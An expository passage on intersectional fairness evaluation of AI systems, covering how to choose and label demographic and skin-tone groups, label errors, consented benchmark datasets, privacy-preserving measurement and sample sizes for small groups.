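Barocas and colleagues distinguish exploratory evaluations, which look for possible disparities, from confirmatory ones, which aim to provide conclusive evidence. A confirmatory evaluation starts with clear hypotheses, needs enough data on every group, and has to account for anything else that could affect performance. These requirements limit it in practice to a small number of groups. They regard most well-known disaggregated evaluations as exploratory. A tester with a long list of groups could run an exploratory test first, then design a confirmatory one for the few that seem to fare worst.

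Testers can deal with other influences, such as glasses in a test of face recognition, in several ways. They can exclude everyone who wears glasses, which makes it easier to attribute a gap in accuracy to gender. But if glasses cause more errors on women's faces than on men's, this hides a gap that users will experience. Testers can instead report results with and without glasses for each gender, which doubles the number of groups. The easiest option is to use photographs that match the people and conditions where the model will be used, but this leaves the cause of any gap uncertain.

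Matching the test set to the place of use also under-represents people who are rare there. Mitchell and colleagues suggest two test sets for a model meant for a workplace where the staff are much alike. One matches the staff, and the other contains people who may be harder for the model, such as children, elderly people and others outside the usual workforce.

The test location also matters. A company can check a face-recognition door lock by running stored photographs through the software or by asking employees and strangers to try the door. Trying the door tests the software in the real lighting and shows how the guard responds when the software rejects someone. It costs more, and outside auditors often cannot arrange it.

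Some choices remove people from the test without anyone noticing. Face-identification software can only identify a face that other software has first detected. If testers use only photographs in which the detector found a face, they leave out the people it missed, and the results overstate how well the system will work for those people.

Testing a group can also impose costs on its members. Someone has to collect their data and record which group they belong to, and Barocas and colleagues warn that such records can be actively harmful. Some people may not want the evaluation at all, whatever its benefits. This seems a good reason to involve members of a group before adding it to the list, especially if the group has reason to fear being on one. (Whether to record a social category such as race or a visible trait such as skin tone is a separate question about labelling.)

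### How teams choose in practice

Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, adapted the advice of Barocas and colleagues and tried it out with teams at three technology companies. The 33 participants came from ten teams that built products such as chatbots, text prediction and fraud detection. Seven teams completed two workshops in which they planned a disaggregated evaluation of their own product. The researchers encouraged them to continue the work between the workshops, which were two to six weeks apart, but none of the teams had discussed the evaluation when they came back.

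Every team named more kinds of affected people than one evaluation could cover, so the researchers asked the teams how they would set priorities. This question prompted more discussion than any other part of the workshops. Several participants wanted to start with the most severe harms, as the procedure above suggests, but many teams had no way to ask affected people what they had experienced and had to guess. One participant proposed multiplying the severity of the harm by the share of users in the group. This favours large groups. A harm ten times as severe would still rank lower if it fell on a group one-twentieth the size.

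Other considerations had less to do with harm. Three of the seven teams talked about prioritising groups whose problems looked easy to fix. A participant on a text-prediction team gave the example of British English speakers, who are probably not among the people the product serves worst. Teams also considered what might go viral or make a bad headline. This sometimes led to the same priorities as considering harm, and one participant ranked speakers of African-American language above British English speakers on both harm and publicity. But choosing groups by the risk of bad publicity favours people who can make their complaints heard.

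Business priorities influenced the choice of measure too. On the fraud-detection team, a strict model suited the people fighting fraud, while the business side wanted one that flagged fewer clients. The technical manager said the customer defines the best metric. The customer was the company running the money-transfer platform, and the people whose payments the software might wrongly block had no part in the discussion. Companies also tend to release products in their most valuable markets first. One product manager worried that if speakers of less profitable languages get a tool that makes people more productive two years after everyone else, the gap between the two groups will widen.

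Without contact with the people affected, participants drew on their own experiences and identities. One said that the team's perspectives strongly influenced which problems it found. Some teams considered collecting test data from colleagues, but another participant pointed out that this would cover only people who "type like us, talk like us". A homogeneous team that does this may have the most trouble finding the groups it knows least about.

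Several participants in Madaio and colleagues' study wanted their company to provide a list of groups that every team must at least consider. Such a list could prevent careless omissions, and a team would have to justify leaving a group out. The researchers doubt that the same list would work everywhere, because who is marginalised differs from place to place.

The study covers three companies and mostly language products, so it does not show how common these habits are. The researchers recruited partly through message boards about fairness in AI, which probably attracted people who care more than most about the subject, so ordinary practice may have been worse.

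### Beyond gender and race

*Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI, published over ten years at four leading venues. Many of these papers study more than one attribute.

| Attribute studied | Papers | Share of 189 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 151 | 79.9% |
| Race or ethnicity | 57 | 30.2% |
| Age | 39 | 20.6% |
| Religion | 36 | 19.1% |
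| Nationality | 25 | 13.2% |
| Gender together with race or ethnicity | 34 | 18.0% |

Fifty-eight papers looked only at gender, and 138 of the 151 papers on gender used only two categories. Their authors most commonly cited convenience, since large datasets with gender labels already exist. Some also argued that gender could serve as an example for other kinds of bias. That seems doubtful when attributes affect a model in different ways. A method that stops a language model from assuming that doctors are men may not help a speech recogniser understand people who stutter. Ghosh and Wilson found very few papers that included this group, and little on caste, which could matter greatly for a model that screens job applicants in India.

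The exact percentages depend on how they searched. Much of the sample comes from research on language, and for two of the venues they screened only the first 250 search results. But gender's lead is so large that the search method probably doesn't explain it.

Evaluators can also choose groups by looking at whom AI has already harmed. Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *Why AI Harms Can't Be Fixed One Identity at a Time*, analysed 5,300 reports about 1,200 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news stories. They used a large language model with a structured set of questions to identify who was harmed in each report and which identity categories applied. The model identified 1,513 harmed subjects with 98% accuracy.

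Age and political identity appeared in the incidents about as often as race and gender. Bogucka and colleagues also found that harm was up to three times greater for certain intersectional groups, namely adolescent girls, lower-class people of colour and upper-class political elites. A tester who crossed only race and gender could not assess any of these groups separately, because the test would group girls with adult women and poor people of colour with rich people of colour.

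Political elites appear in incident databases partly because journalists are more likely to report a fake video of a minister than one of a shop assistant. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that raw counts combine how often people report incidents, how many people a system reaches and how often it harms them. News-based databases also favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow and widespread harm. A job applicant unfairly rejected by software may never find out, so the case is unlikely to be reported.

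A single entry can also cover many victims. Mengesha and colleagues searched the same database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 12 matching incidents for 2025. They estimated that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, because some entries described many cases. The threefold figure therefore describes a pattern in documented harm, not how much more risk an adolescent girl faces than someone else.

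The results also depend on what researchers search the database for. *AI for All* (2024) looked for incidents related to diversity and inclusion and found 189 among 551, with race the most common attribute and gender second. This search may favour attributes that people already associate with discrimination, whereas Bogucka and colleagues started from everyone who was harmed. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) measures how often two harmed groups appear in the same incident, and warns that its figures do not represent all AI harm. Even when two groups appear together, the incident may not have harmed anyone who belongs to both. For example, an incident that harms some women and some children has not necessarily harmed girls.

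Incident reports can help evaluators find groups to add to the test list. A group's absence from the reports is a poor reason to remove it from the list, because its members may have been harmed without anyone reporting it.

### A chest X-ray classifier in Boston and Hanoi

Suppose a hospital in Boston wants software to read chest X-rays and put the most urgent patients at the front of the queue. A busy hospital could foreseeably misuse it by sending home every patient the software clears, without having a radiologist look at the image. The software affects the patients, who will not operate it and may not know it exists.

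For a sick patient, a false all-clear is a worse error than a wrong diagnosis. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) focused on false all-clears in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* because a patient who receives the wrong diagnosis still sees a clinician, who may notice the mistake. They measured the underdiagnosis rate, the share of patients with something wrong on their X-ray whom the classifier labels "no finding".

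Several attributes could affect that rate. Disease can look different on an X-ray depending on a patient's age and sex. Race and insurance could affect the labels, which software extracts from radiologists' reports. If doctors have tended to miss disease in some groups, the classifier will learn from records in which those patients look healthy. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used insurance as an imperfect stand-in for socioeconomic status, because Medicaid, a public programme, covers Americans with low incomes. Insurance could also affect how much harm an error does, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor has fewer chances to have a missed disease caught later.

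Race can affect an X-ray in ways that people can't reliably see, so a tester can't rule out an effect by looking at the images. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three radiologists did only slightly better than chance when they guessed patients' race from X-rays. A simple classifier using the internal data of an AI model did much better, scoring 0.78 at picking out Black patients on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

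American medicine also has a documented history of underdiagnosing women, Black patients and poor patients, so the attributes to test in Boston are sex, age, race and insurance. All four can affect the diagnoses used as labels, which is a reason to test them in combination.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues did this with 371,858 images from a Boston hospital. Underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and those on Medicaid. Rates were highest among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. An earlier study, *CheXclusion* (2020), had also found that Medicaid patients fared worst of the insurance groups. The 2021 team reported excluding groups of 15 or fewer, and patients on Medicare, whose results they could not separate from the effect of age.

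Part of the result reversed when the team instead calculated the share of all-clears that were wrong. Women did better than men on this measure, and young patients did better than old ones. Few young patients are sick, so most of their all-clears are correct even if the classifier misses many of the sick ones. A hospital manager might be interested in the share of wrong all-clears, but a sick 18-year-old has more reason to care about the underdiagnosis rate.

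The pattern did not hold at every American site either. In images from a government research hospital that admits only patients with illnesses under study, men and patients over 80 had the highest underdiagnosis rates. The result for patients over 80 is based on only 37 relevant images, and the hospital's unusual mix of patients may also have contributed to it.

Newer models still have this problem. Yang and colleagues tested one that learned from X-rays paired with written reports instead of from disease labels. On the Boston images, it underdiagnosed women, Black patients and adults aged 18 to 40 more often than others, and Black women at especially high rates. A hospital deciding whether to let software take over part of radiologists' work needs to know how the model's gaps between groups compare with theirs. Yang and colleagues compared the model with three radiologists on three conditions,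 using a separate set of images from California. The gap between Black women and white men was larger for the model than for the radiologists.

If a hospital in Hanoi wants the same software, two of the four attributes need rethinking. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) audited classifiers on images from both countries.

| Attribute | Possible route | In the Boston data? | In the Vietnamese data? |
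|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Image, labels | Yes | Usable for 49% of test images |
| Age | Image, labels | Yes | Missing for 69% of test images |
| Race | Labels, possibly image | Yes | No |
| Insurance | Labels, later care | Yes | No |

The researchers chose not to impose American categories on the Vietnamese data. Medicaid does not exist in Vietnam, and the American racial categories would label nearly every patient at a Hanoi hospital "Asian". Money and ethnicity may still affect care there, even though the data has no columns for them. A tester would have to ask local doctors and patients what decides who gets good care. The answer might be distance from a large hospital, the ability to pay fees, or belonging to an ethnic minority, and the hospital may not record any of these.

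How the hospital uses the scores also matters. The classifier scores each X-ray for each disease, and someone has to set the threshold above which it flags the disease. Pham and colleagues kept the same scores but lowered the thresholds for rare diseases, aiming to miss fewer people in the worst-served group.

| | Boston, before | Boston, after | Vietnam, before | Vietnam, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
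| Rare-disease cases missed | 86.6% | 74.1% | 47.1% | 26.9% |
| Missed in the worst-served insurance group | 90.2% | 81.9% | No data | No data |
| Rare-disease flags per 100 X-rays | 6.4 | 19.3 | 4.9 | 38.9 |

Patients benefited in both places, but in Vietnam the number of flags rose almost eightfold, and a hospital with few radiologists might not be able to check them all. A stricter threshold there produced 18.2 flags per 100 X-rays but missed 31.3% of cases. The right threshold depends on how many staff the hospital has, and that choice affects how many people are missed in each group.

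The audit breaks down results for each disease by one patient attribute at a time, so the Boston hospital cannot use it to learn whether Black women on Medicaid fare worse than other women on Medicaid. In Vietnam, even the figures for single attributes are unreliable. After the change, the classifier missed 15.7% of cases in the worse-served sex but 26.9% overall, which would be impossible if both figures covered the same patients and counted each case equally. The likely explanation is that many patients have no recorded sex and that the rates are averages over diseases, one of which had only three cases. A tester in Hanoi would need the hospital to record both sex and age before testing combinations of the two.

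## Assigning people to demographic, cultural and phenotypic categories

To test a model on Black women over 60, an evaluator has to decide who counts as Black, who counts as a woman, and who makes those judgements. Every person in the test set needs a label for each attribute, and any label can be wrong, missing, or largely unrelated to the cause of the model's errors. These problems affect combined groups more than single attributes, because one wrong label is enough to put someone in the wrong group.

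### Three kinds of category

Censuses and discrimination laws use demographic categories, such as age, gender and race. Cultural categories include language, dialect, religion and caste. Phenotypic categories describe observable physical traits, such as skin colour or hair type. A person's demographic category does not always predict their cultural or phenotypic one. For example, a woman in Brazil might describe herself as white, speak with a regional accent and have skin that an annotator abroad would call dark.

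The right kind of category depends on how the errors arise. A camera records light reflected from skin, so skin colour suits a test of face detection. Race suits a test of a hiring screen that learned from past decisions, because employers may have treated applicants according to their perceived race. Skin colour may matter there too, since darker-skinned members of the same minority often fare worse at work. A program that reads or transcribes language receives no image of the speaker, so dialect or language is a better choice, as is caste where surnames reveal it.

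Evaluators sometimes use whatever labels they already have. *Towards Measuring Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2021) added transcripts to Meta's Casual Conversations video dataset to compare speech recognisers across age, gender and apparent skin tone. The researchers acknowledge that skin tone may matter less for speech than for images. They kept it because the labels existed and because skin tone may correlate with characteristics that do cause errors. A developer could not tell from a gap between skin tones which accents to collect, and poor performance on a dialect whose speakers have many skin tones might not show up at all.

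Race is the hardest category to justify. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) objects that fairness researchers tend to reduce it to one variable with a few interchangeable values, and rarely ask where the categories came from or whether they suit the test. Racial categories also vary by country. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026), a LinkedIn paper, notes that the United States has a standard federal list, while in the European Union the divisions that matter may be migration status, religion, Roma descent or African descent, depending on the member state. A 2024 revision of the American list added a Middle Eastern or North African category, which federal agencies must adopt by March 2029, so older and newer records may put the same person in different groups.

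### Where labels come from

| Source | What it measures | How it tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | How people describe themselves | Few people answer, and they may differ from those who don't |
| Annotators | How a person looks to someone else | Judgements vary with lighting and with the annotator's background |
| Records | What an organisation wrote down | Entries are missing, out of date or based on a clerk's guess |
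| Inference from names or places | How common a group is among similar people | Mistakes follow income and neighbourhood |

Only self-report can establish someone's gender identity. But perceived race may explain a landlord's decision to turn away a tenant better than the tenant's self-reported race, because the landlord reacts to what they see. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, recommend self-reported labels for studying how a model treats its users' identities, and perceived labels for studying how it handles people's appearance. Tests of image generators have to use perceived or measured labels, because the people in the images do not exist.

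Labels based on perception should be described as perceived. *HumaniBench* (2025), a benchmark built from news photographs, labels attributes such as age, gender and race, and its documentation warns that these labels are not claims about how anyone identifies. The difference between perception and identity matters most for people whom strangers often misread. If annotators label a transgender woman as a man and a gender classifier does the same, the test will count the classifier's answer as correct.

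### How wrong labels change a gap

Suppose a face recogniser fails on 20% of the 100 darker-skinned women in a test set and on 5% of the other 900 people. Annotators then mislabel a random 10% of each group as belonging to the other.

| | Really darker-skinned women | Really other people | Expected errors | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled darker-skinned women | 90 | 90 | 22.5 | 12.5% |
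| Labelled other people | 10 | 810 | 42.5 | 5.2% |

The real gap is 15 points, but mislabeling 10% of each group reduces the measured gap to 7.3. Half of the people labeled "darker-skinned women" belong to the other group, which is nine times as large, so its mislabeled 10% equals the number of darker-skinned women who are labeled correctly. With 500 people in each group, the same error rate would reduce the gap only to 12 points.

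Labeling errors also accumulate when evaluators combine attributes. If the labels for each attribute are 90% accurate and the errors are independent, 81% of people have the right labels on two attributes and about 66% on four. A small measured gap for a combined group is therefore weak evidence that the model works well for that group, unless the evaluator knows how accurate the labels are.

Mistakes in assigning people to groups can exaggerate a gap between groups, or make one appear where none exists, if the mistakes are not random. American lenders generally may not require credit card or car loan applicants to state their race, although they have to show that they do not discriminate by it. Regulators have used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that someone belongs to each racial group from census figures on surnames and places. It assumes that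 surname and place are unrelated among people of the same race. An analyst can then assign each person to a group if the probability for that group passes a threshold.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) uses a hypothetical lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one to show what can go wrong.

| | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
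|---|---|---|
| Rich neighbourhood | 70 of 70 approved | 30 of 30 approved |
| Poor neighbourhood | 0 of 30 approved | 0 of 70 approved |

The true approval rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 points. An analyst who knows only people's neighbourhoods, and assigns each person to the larger group there, will find a gap of 100 points.

In their second example, the lender approves 70% of the advantaged group and 80% of the disadvantaged group in the rich neighbourhood, and 20% and 30% in the poor one. The true gap is 10 points in favour of the advantaged group, because most of the disadvantaged group live in the poor neighbourhood, but the analyst finds a gap of 46. If the lender approved another 10% of the disadvantaged group in each neighbourhood, the true gap would disappear, but the analyst would still find a gap of 42.

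This has mattered in practice. BISG supported a $98 million fine against a major car lender, and the case became controversial partly because later studies found that the method appeared to overstate disparities.

Chen and colleagues propose counting people fractionally instead. Each resident of the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of the advantaged group and 0.3 of a member of the other. In the first example this gives the correct gap of 40 points, because race makes no difference among neighbours. If a lender favours white applicants over their Black neighbours, fractional counting understates the gap, because it treats both groups as having the same approval rate within each neighbourhood. The method is therefore weakest at detecting direct discrimination between people who live in the same place. On real mortgage data, Chen and colleagues found that assigning people by threshold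 generally overstated the gap, while fractional counting tended to understate it.

### The Fitzpatrick scale

The Harvard dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick developed his scale in 1975 to help doctors choose a safe dose of ultraviolet light when treating psoriasis in "persons with white skin". According to *Melanometry for objective evaluation of skin pigmentation in pulse oximetry studies*, the original method was a questionnaire about how a patient's skin responded to the sun, regardless of its colour.

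Types V and VI of the Fitzpatrick scale were added later, for brown and black skin. *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity* explains that types I to IV depend on the skin's reaction to ultraviolet light, while types V and VI depend on pigmentation or ethnic origin. Most of the world's darker skin tones share the last few types. *Gender Shades* and many later audits have nevertheless used the scale to classify skin colour.

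People also apply the Fitzpatrick scale differently. Goon, Banfield and colleagues (2021), in *Skin cancers in skin types IV–VI*, report that Europeans may classify many people from Asia and North Africa as type V, while people living in parts of those regions may consider the local population mostly type III or IV. An audit that divides the scale between types III and IV, as *Gender Shades* did, could therefore put the same person in either group. Self-reports are less accurate than a trained dermatologist's assessment, and the community someone lives in influences how they report their own skin type.

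*Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested four AI models from 2025 on judging skin type from images, and accepted answers that were one type off. Even that tolerance is generous on a six-point scale, because with equal numbers of each type, a model that always answered "III" would score 50%. On one dataset, Phi-4 Multimodal scored 49.9% and Qwen 2.5 Omni 50.0%, no better than that. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87.8%. An evaluator who wants a model to label a test set would first need to check the model's accuracy on each skin type, without the tolerance.

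### The Monk scale

Ellis Monk, a sociologist at Harvard, designed a ten-shade scale to cover a wider range of skin tones. Annotators compare a person with colour samples instead of asking about sunburn. The older von Luschan chart is finer, with 36 shades, but annotators struggle to tell neighbouring shades apart.

Schumann and colleagues, who include Monk, tested the scale on photographs of 19 people in varied lighting. Five annotators from each of India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana rated each image. The median rating was within one shade of Monk's own for 18 of the 19 people. This agreement is close enough to separate broad bands of skin tone, but it gives less support to a test that treats all ten shades as separate groups.

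A test in five countries found systematic differences in how annotators from different regions rated the same skin. In a smaller test with professional photographers, most ratings of one person's skin fell between 3 and 5 in India and between 5 and 7 in the United States, but the photographers' ratings differed significantly on only three of about 36 images, hardly more than chance would produce. The researchers recommend at least ten ratings for a difficult image, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three. If evaluators know where people will use the model, they may do better to hire annotators there.

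Occupation can also matter. In a pilot, dermatologists tended to judge the skin under a person's clothes, as they would in a clinic, while photographers judged the skin they could see.

### Adding hue

Both scales run from light to dark, but skin also varies between red and yellow. Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, measure this with a standard colour system called CIELAB, which gives every colour three coordinates. L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. Positive values of a* mean red, and positive values of b* mean yellow. The hue angle combines the last two:

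hue angle = arctan(b* / a*)

A hue angle of 0° is red and 90° is yellow. Suppose two people have a lightness of 65. One has a* = 15 and b* = 15, which gives a hue angle of 45°. The other has a* = 10 and b* = 20, which gives about 63°. Thong and colleagues call skin "light" above a lightness of 60 and "yellow" above a hue angle of 55°, so both people are light but only the second is yellow. An older measure, the individual typology angle, uses only lightness and b*, so it misses differences in redness, which a* measures.

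Measuring skin hue as well as lightness identifies groups that a light-to-dark scale misses. In CelebAMask-HQ, a common collection of celebrity faces, about 26% of the images show darker skin, but only 6.3% show skin that is both darker and yellower. In FFHQ-Ageing, 4.7% of the images show skin that is both. Thong and colleagues also found that classifiers tended to rate people with redder skin as smiling more. A smile detector could therefore do equally well on light and dark skin and still misjudge people with yellower skin. Age complicates this grouping because Asian people's skin tends to become yellower as it darkens with age, while white people's skin tends to become redder.

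These numbers describe the skin as it appears in the image, which depends on the lighting and the camera. *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (2024) measured the skin itself, using a handheld sensor on volunteers' hands and cheeks under a standard light. The sensor seems the better choice for evaluating a medical device that shines light through a finger. Image measurements are the relevant ones for a face detector, but an evaluator who uses only the image cannot tell whether a face looks dark because of the person's skin or because the room was dim.

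Changing the skin-tone scale can change an audit's result even if the model's answers stay the same. Suppose errors rise sharply only for the two darkest Monk shades. A scale that merges those shades with lighter ones will hide the increase in an average, much as a single error rate for all women hides the errors on darker-skinned women. Moving a cut-off has a similar effect because it moves people between groups. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) forms groups from continuous measurements of skin colour, which at least lets evaluators test the cut-offs. Two audits that report results for "darker skin" are comparable only if they used the same scale, cut-off and labelling method.

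### How finely to divide a category

"Asian Pacific Islander" is an American category that activists adopted in the late 1960s to unite different groups. It covers Japanese, Hmong and Cambodian Americans, among many others, whose incomes and histories differ widely.

Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, tested how much it matters how people are divided into groups. They used California census data to train a baseline model and five methods designed to make predictions fairer. The tasks included predicting income and predicting whether someone's journey to work took more than 20 minutes. In different runs, the training data labelled Asian and Pacific Islander people as one group, two groups, or more than ten. They always evaluated the results on the finest groups, measuring the largest difference between any two groups in true positive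 rate (the share of actual positives that a model finds).

The finest labels did not always produce the smallest difference, and no other level of detail was best for every method and task. On journey times, the smallest difference any method achieved was 0.03, which came from training with two groups. This may be because a model can learn accidental patterns from a group with few examples, or because similar groups benefit from sharing data.

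The researchers ran a similar test on people whose recorded race was "Other". They tried keeping these people as a separate group, moving each person to the racial group of the most similar person in the data, and leaving them out of the training. A separate group was often best for predicting employment, but two methods predicted income better when the researchers moved people. People who choose "Other" often have something in common, since 97% of those who chose it in the 2000 census also described themselves as Hispanic. Wang and colleagues warn against reassigning people without human oversight because it could, for instance, put non-binary people into a gender they do not belong to.

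They advise choosing the training groups by experiment but evaluating on the finest groups available. Merging groups can give a model more examples to learn from during training, but during evaluation it has no such benefit and can hide a group the model fails on. For small groups, they suggest reporting the uncertainty and adding results for the larger group each belongs to.

The experiment left out any Asian or Pacific Islander group with fewer than 300 people, or with too few positive or negative cases, so it provides little evidence about the smallest communities. It also divided only one attribute, though the researchers expect the same reasoning to apply to combinations of attributes, where groups shrink faster.

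### Datasets built with consent

Many test sets consist of photographs taken from the internet without permission, with labels that annotators guessed. Meta's Casual Conversations v2 and Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) instead show people who agreed to take part.

| | Casual Conversations v2 (2023) | FHIBE (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 26,467 videos | 10,318 images |
| People | 5,567 | 1,981 |
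| Places | 7 countries | 81 countries or areas |
| Gender label | Gender identity | Pronouns |
| Origin label | Country and region | Ancestry |
| Skin scale | Fitzpatrick and Monk | Fitzpatrick |

For *The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (2023), Porgali, Albiero and colleagues paid people in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Vietnam, the Philippines and the United States to record themselves. Participants could state their age, gender, language or dialect, disabilities, physical attributes, adornments and location. Annotators labelled skin tone, voice pitch, recording conditions and activity. They judged pitch from sound alone so that a speaker's apparent gender would not influence them.

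The videos have labels on both skin scales, so evaluators can check whether a result holds on both. They also need to watch for differences in age and gender between countries. The median participant is 25 in India and 34 in the United States, and India has a much higher ratio of men to women than the other countries. A gap in results between age groups could therefore partly reflect differences between countries.

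The paper describes the data but doesn't report how any model performed, so it has no findings on combined groups. Elobaid later used the videos to compare models by age, gender, skin tone, language and country, but only one attribute at a time. Another test, which used a different collection of faces, did combine race and gender. Models had to judge whether two photographs showed the same person. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 80.1% of the time for Asian women and at least 87.5% of the time for every other group. Gemma 3n did worst on Indian women, at 64.2%.

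Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, used FHIBE to test models on eight tasks, including detecting and matching faces and locating people in images. The largest disparities were between groups that combined several attributes. Combinations that included both skin tone and ancestry had much larger disparities than those with only one of them, which suggests that skin tone is a poor substitute for ancestry. Part of that increase may come simply from dividing people into smaller groups.

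Across the tasks, models more often did best on groups of people who were aged 18 to 29, had lighter skin or had Asian ancestry, and worst on groups who were over 50, had darker skin or had African ancestry. But the ranking of groups varied by model. The face detector RetinaFace did worst on people with "he/him" pronouns, type II skin and African ancestry. Another detector, MTCNN, did worst on people with "he/him" pronouns, type IV skin and European ancestry, and best on people with "she/her" pronouns, type II skin and African ancestry. An evaluator who tested MTCNN only on the groups that RetinaFace did poorly on would have missed MTCNN's worst result.

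The detailed labels also helped explain some gaps. RetinaFace did worse on people with "he/him" pronouns partly because more of them were bald. Face matching was less accurate for people with "she/her" pronouns, which the researchers traced to greater variation in hairstyles. A developer could respond by making the model more robust to changes of hairstyle, without collecting more photographs of women.

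Models that locate people were more accurate for darker skin on FHIBE but more accurate for lighter skin on FACET, an earlier dataset. When Xiang and colleagues looked only at FHIBE images that showed most of the body, they found no significant difference by skin tone. Differences in pose and framing may therefore explain much of the difference between the two results.

FHIBE's size limits which intersectional groups it can be used to compare. Crossing age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone produces 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each. When comparing the best and worst groups, the team included only those with at least ten people. Adding more images would be expensive. The team collected 28,703 images for nearly $308,500, or about $30 for each one it kept, and spent around $450,000 more on checks, legal services and a data platform. It also relied mainly on self-reports, which have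 known weaknesses for Fitzpatrick skin types, especially across many countries.

### Measuring disadvantage without exposing people

Detailed labels make people easier to identify and target. According to Osoba and colleagues, the main risks of collecting race data are that someone may identify people from supposedly anonymous data, or that a company may later use the data for another purpose, including discrimination. These harms are worst for the people the measurement is supposed to help. But without any data, the company cannot find out whether its systems treat these people worse.

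One way to protect participants is to collect or publish less. FHIBE asked for pronouns instead of gender identity because people are more likely to share their pronouns publicly. It also painted over bystanders and lets participants withdraw their images at any time. It published disability, pregnancy, height and weight only in aggregate, so outside researchers cannot use it to test whether a model fails disabled women. Casual Conversations v2 allows that test because its public labels include disability, but this puts participants at greater risk. Relying on consent may also leave people out, since those with the most reason to fear being on a list are probably the least likely to volunteer.

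LinkedIn tried to measure disparities without keeping anyone's race on file. About 6% of its American members have stated their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey, a group too small and unrepresentative for general testing. The company therefore combines these answers with BISG estimates and splits the work between two teams.

1. The testing team prepares a set of racial probabilities for each member. It first replaces some survey answers at random, so that no single record proves what a person said.
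2. The product team holds the scores and outcomes from the system under test.
3. Both teams encrypt members' identifiers in a way that lets them match records without revealing whose they are.
4. The testing team adds up the encrypted results for each group, using the probabilities as weights. The product team decrypts only the totals.
5. The teams delete all data on individual members.

Osoba and colleagues used this method on two ranking systems and found no statistically significant sign of bias in either. However, a finding of no gap from this method is weaker evidence than it looks. The encryption protects members' privacy but doesn't make the race estimates more accurate. When a surname and address are weak predictors of someone's race, that person counts almost equally towards every group, which pulls any measured gap towards zero. The reported margins of uncertainty don't account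 for this. The test also excludes members outside the United States and in some states with strict privacy laws.

For one of the two systems, the team also merged six racial groups into two, because comparing every pair of groups would have needed more data. The merged result could hide a failure on any one of the six. LinkedIn sets a minimum size for the groups it measures, which makes individuals harder to identify but can leave the smallest intersectional groups with no result.

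## Measuring performance when groups are small

Each new attribute splits the people in a test set into smaller groups. With n yes-or-no attributes there are 2^n groups, so ten attributes make 1,024. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count the groups for a modest European list of attributes. It has three yes-or-no attributes (such as whether someone is white), three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 groups. The list leaves out age, which the law also protects.

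A test set that looks large can have very few people in some groups once two or three attributes are combined. Herlihy and colleagues' sample of 5,000 hospital patients with diabetes included 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and only six Hispanic women over 80. Of the 32 combinations of gender, age and race, eight had fewer than ten patients and nearly half had fewer than 25. In *KAISEN* (2026), which audits models that predict clinical risk, the median group has 308 patients and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, has 30.

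### How many people a test needs

If a tester repeated a test with different people from the same group, the measured error rate would change a little by luck. The standard error describes the typical size of that change. For n people with a true error rate of p, it is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a model's true error rate for a group is 10% and the test includes 100 people from that group, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points. About 95% of such tests give a rate within 1.96 standard errors of the true one, or between about 4% and 16%.

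The same formula gives the number of people a test needs. To estimate a 10% error rate to within 3 points at 95% confidence, a tester needs 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03², or about 384 people. Six yes-or-no attributes make 64 groups, so a test with groups of equal size needs about 24,600 people. Halving the margin to 1.5 points would take four times as many. With 384 people in each of two groups, the margin on the difference between their error rates is about 4.2 points, because both rates are uncertain.

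Groups are rarely equal in size, though. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a random sample would need about 38,400 people to include 384 of its members. Many measures also use only part of each group. A false negative rate counts only actual positives, so if one person in ten has the disease, the tester needs about 3,840 people per group to get 384 positives. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a content moderation system, warns that a group's full size therefore overstates the evidence behind such a measure.

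Repeated records from the same person can also make a sample look larger than it is. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares two racial groups of diabetes patients, using 43 hospital readmissions from 38 patients in one group and 31 from 24 patients in the other. Herlihy and colleagues tested speech recognisers on 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers. They found an interaction between race and gender when they treated every recording as independent. After they averaged each speaker's recordings, race and gender still had separate effects, but the evidence for an interaction disappeared.

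### Error rates near zero

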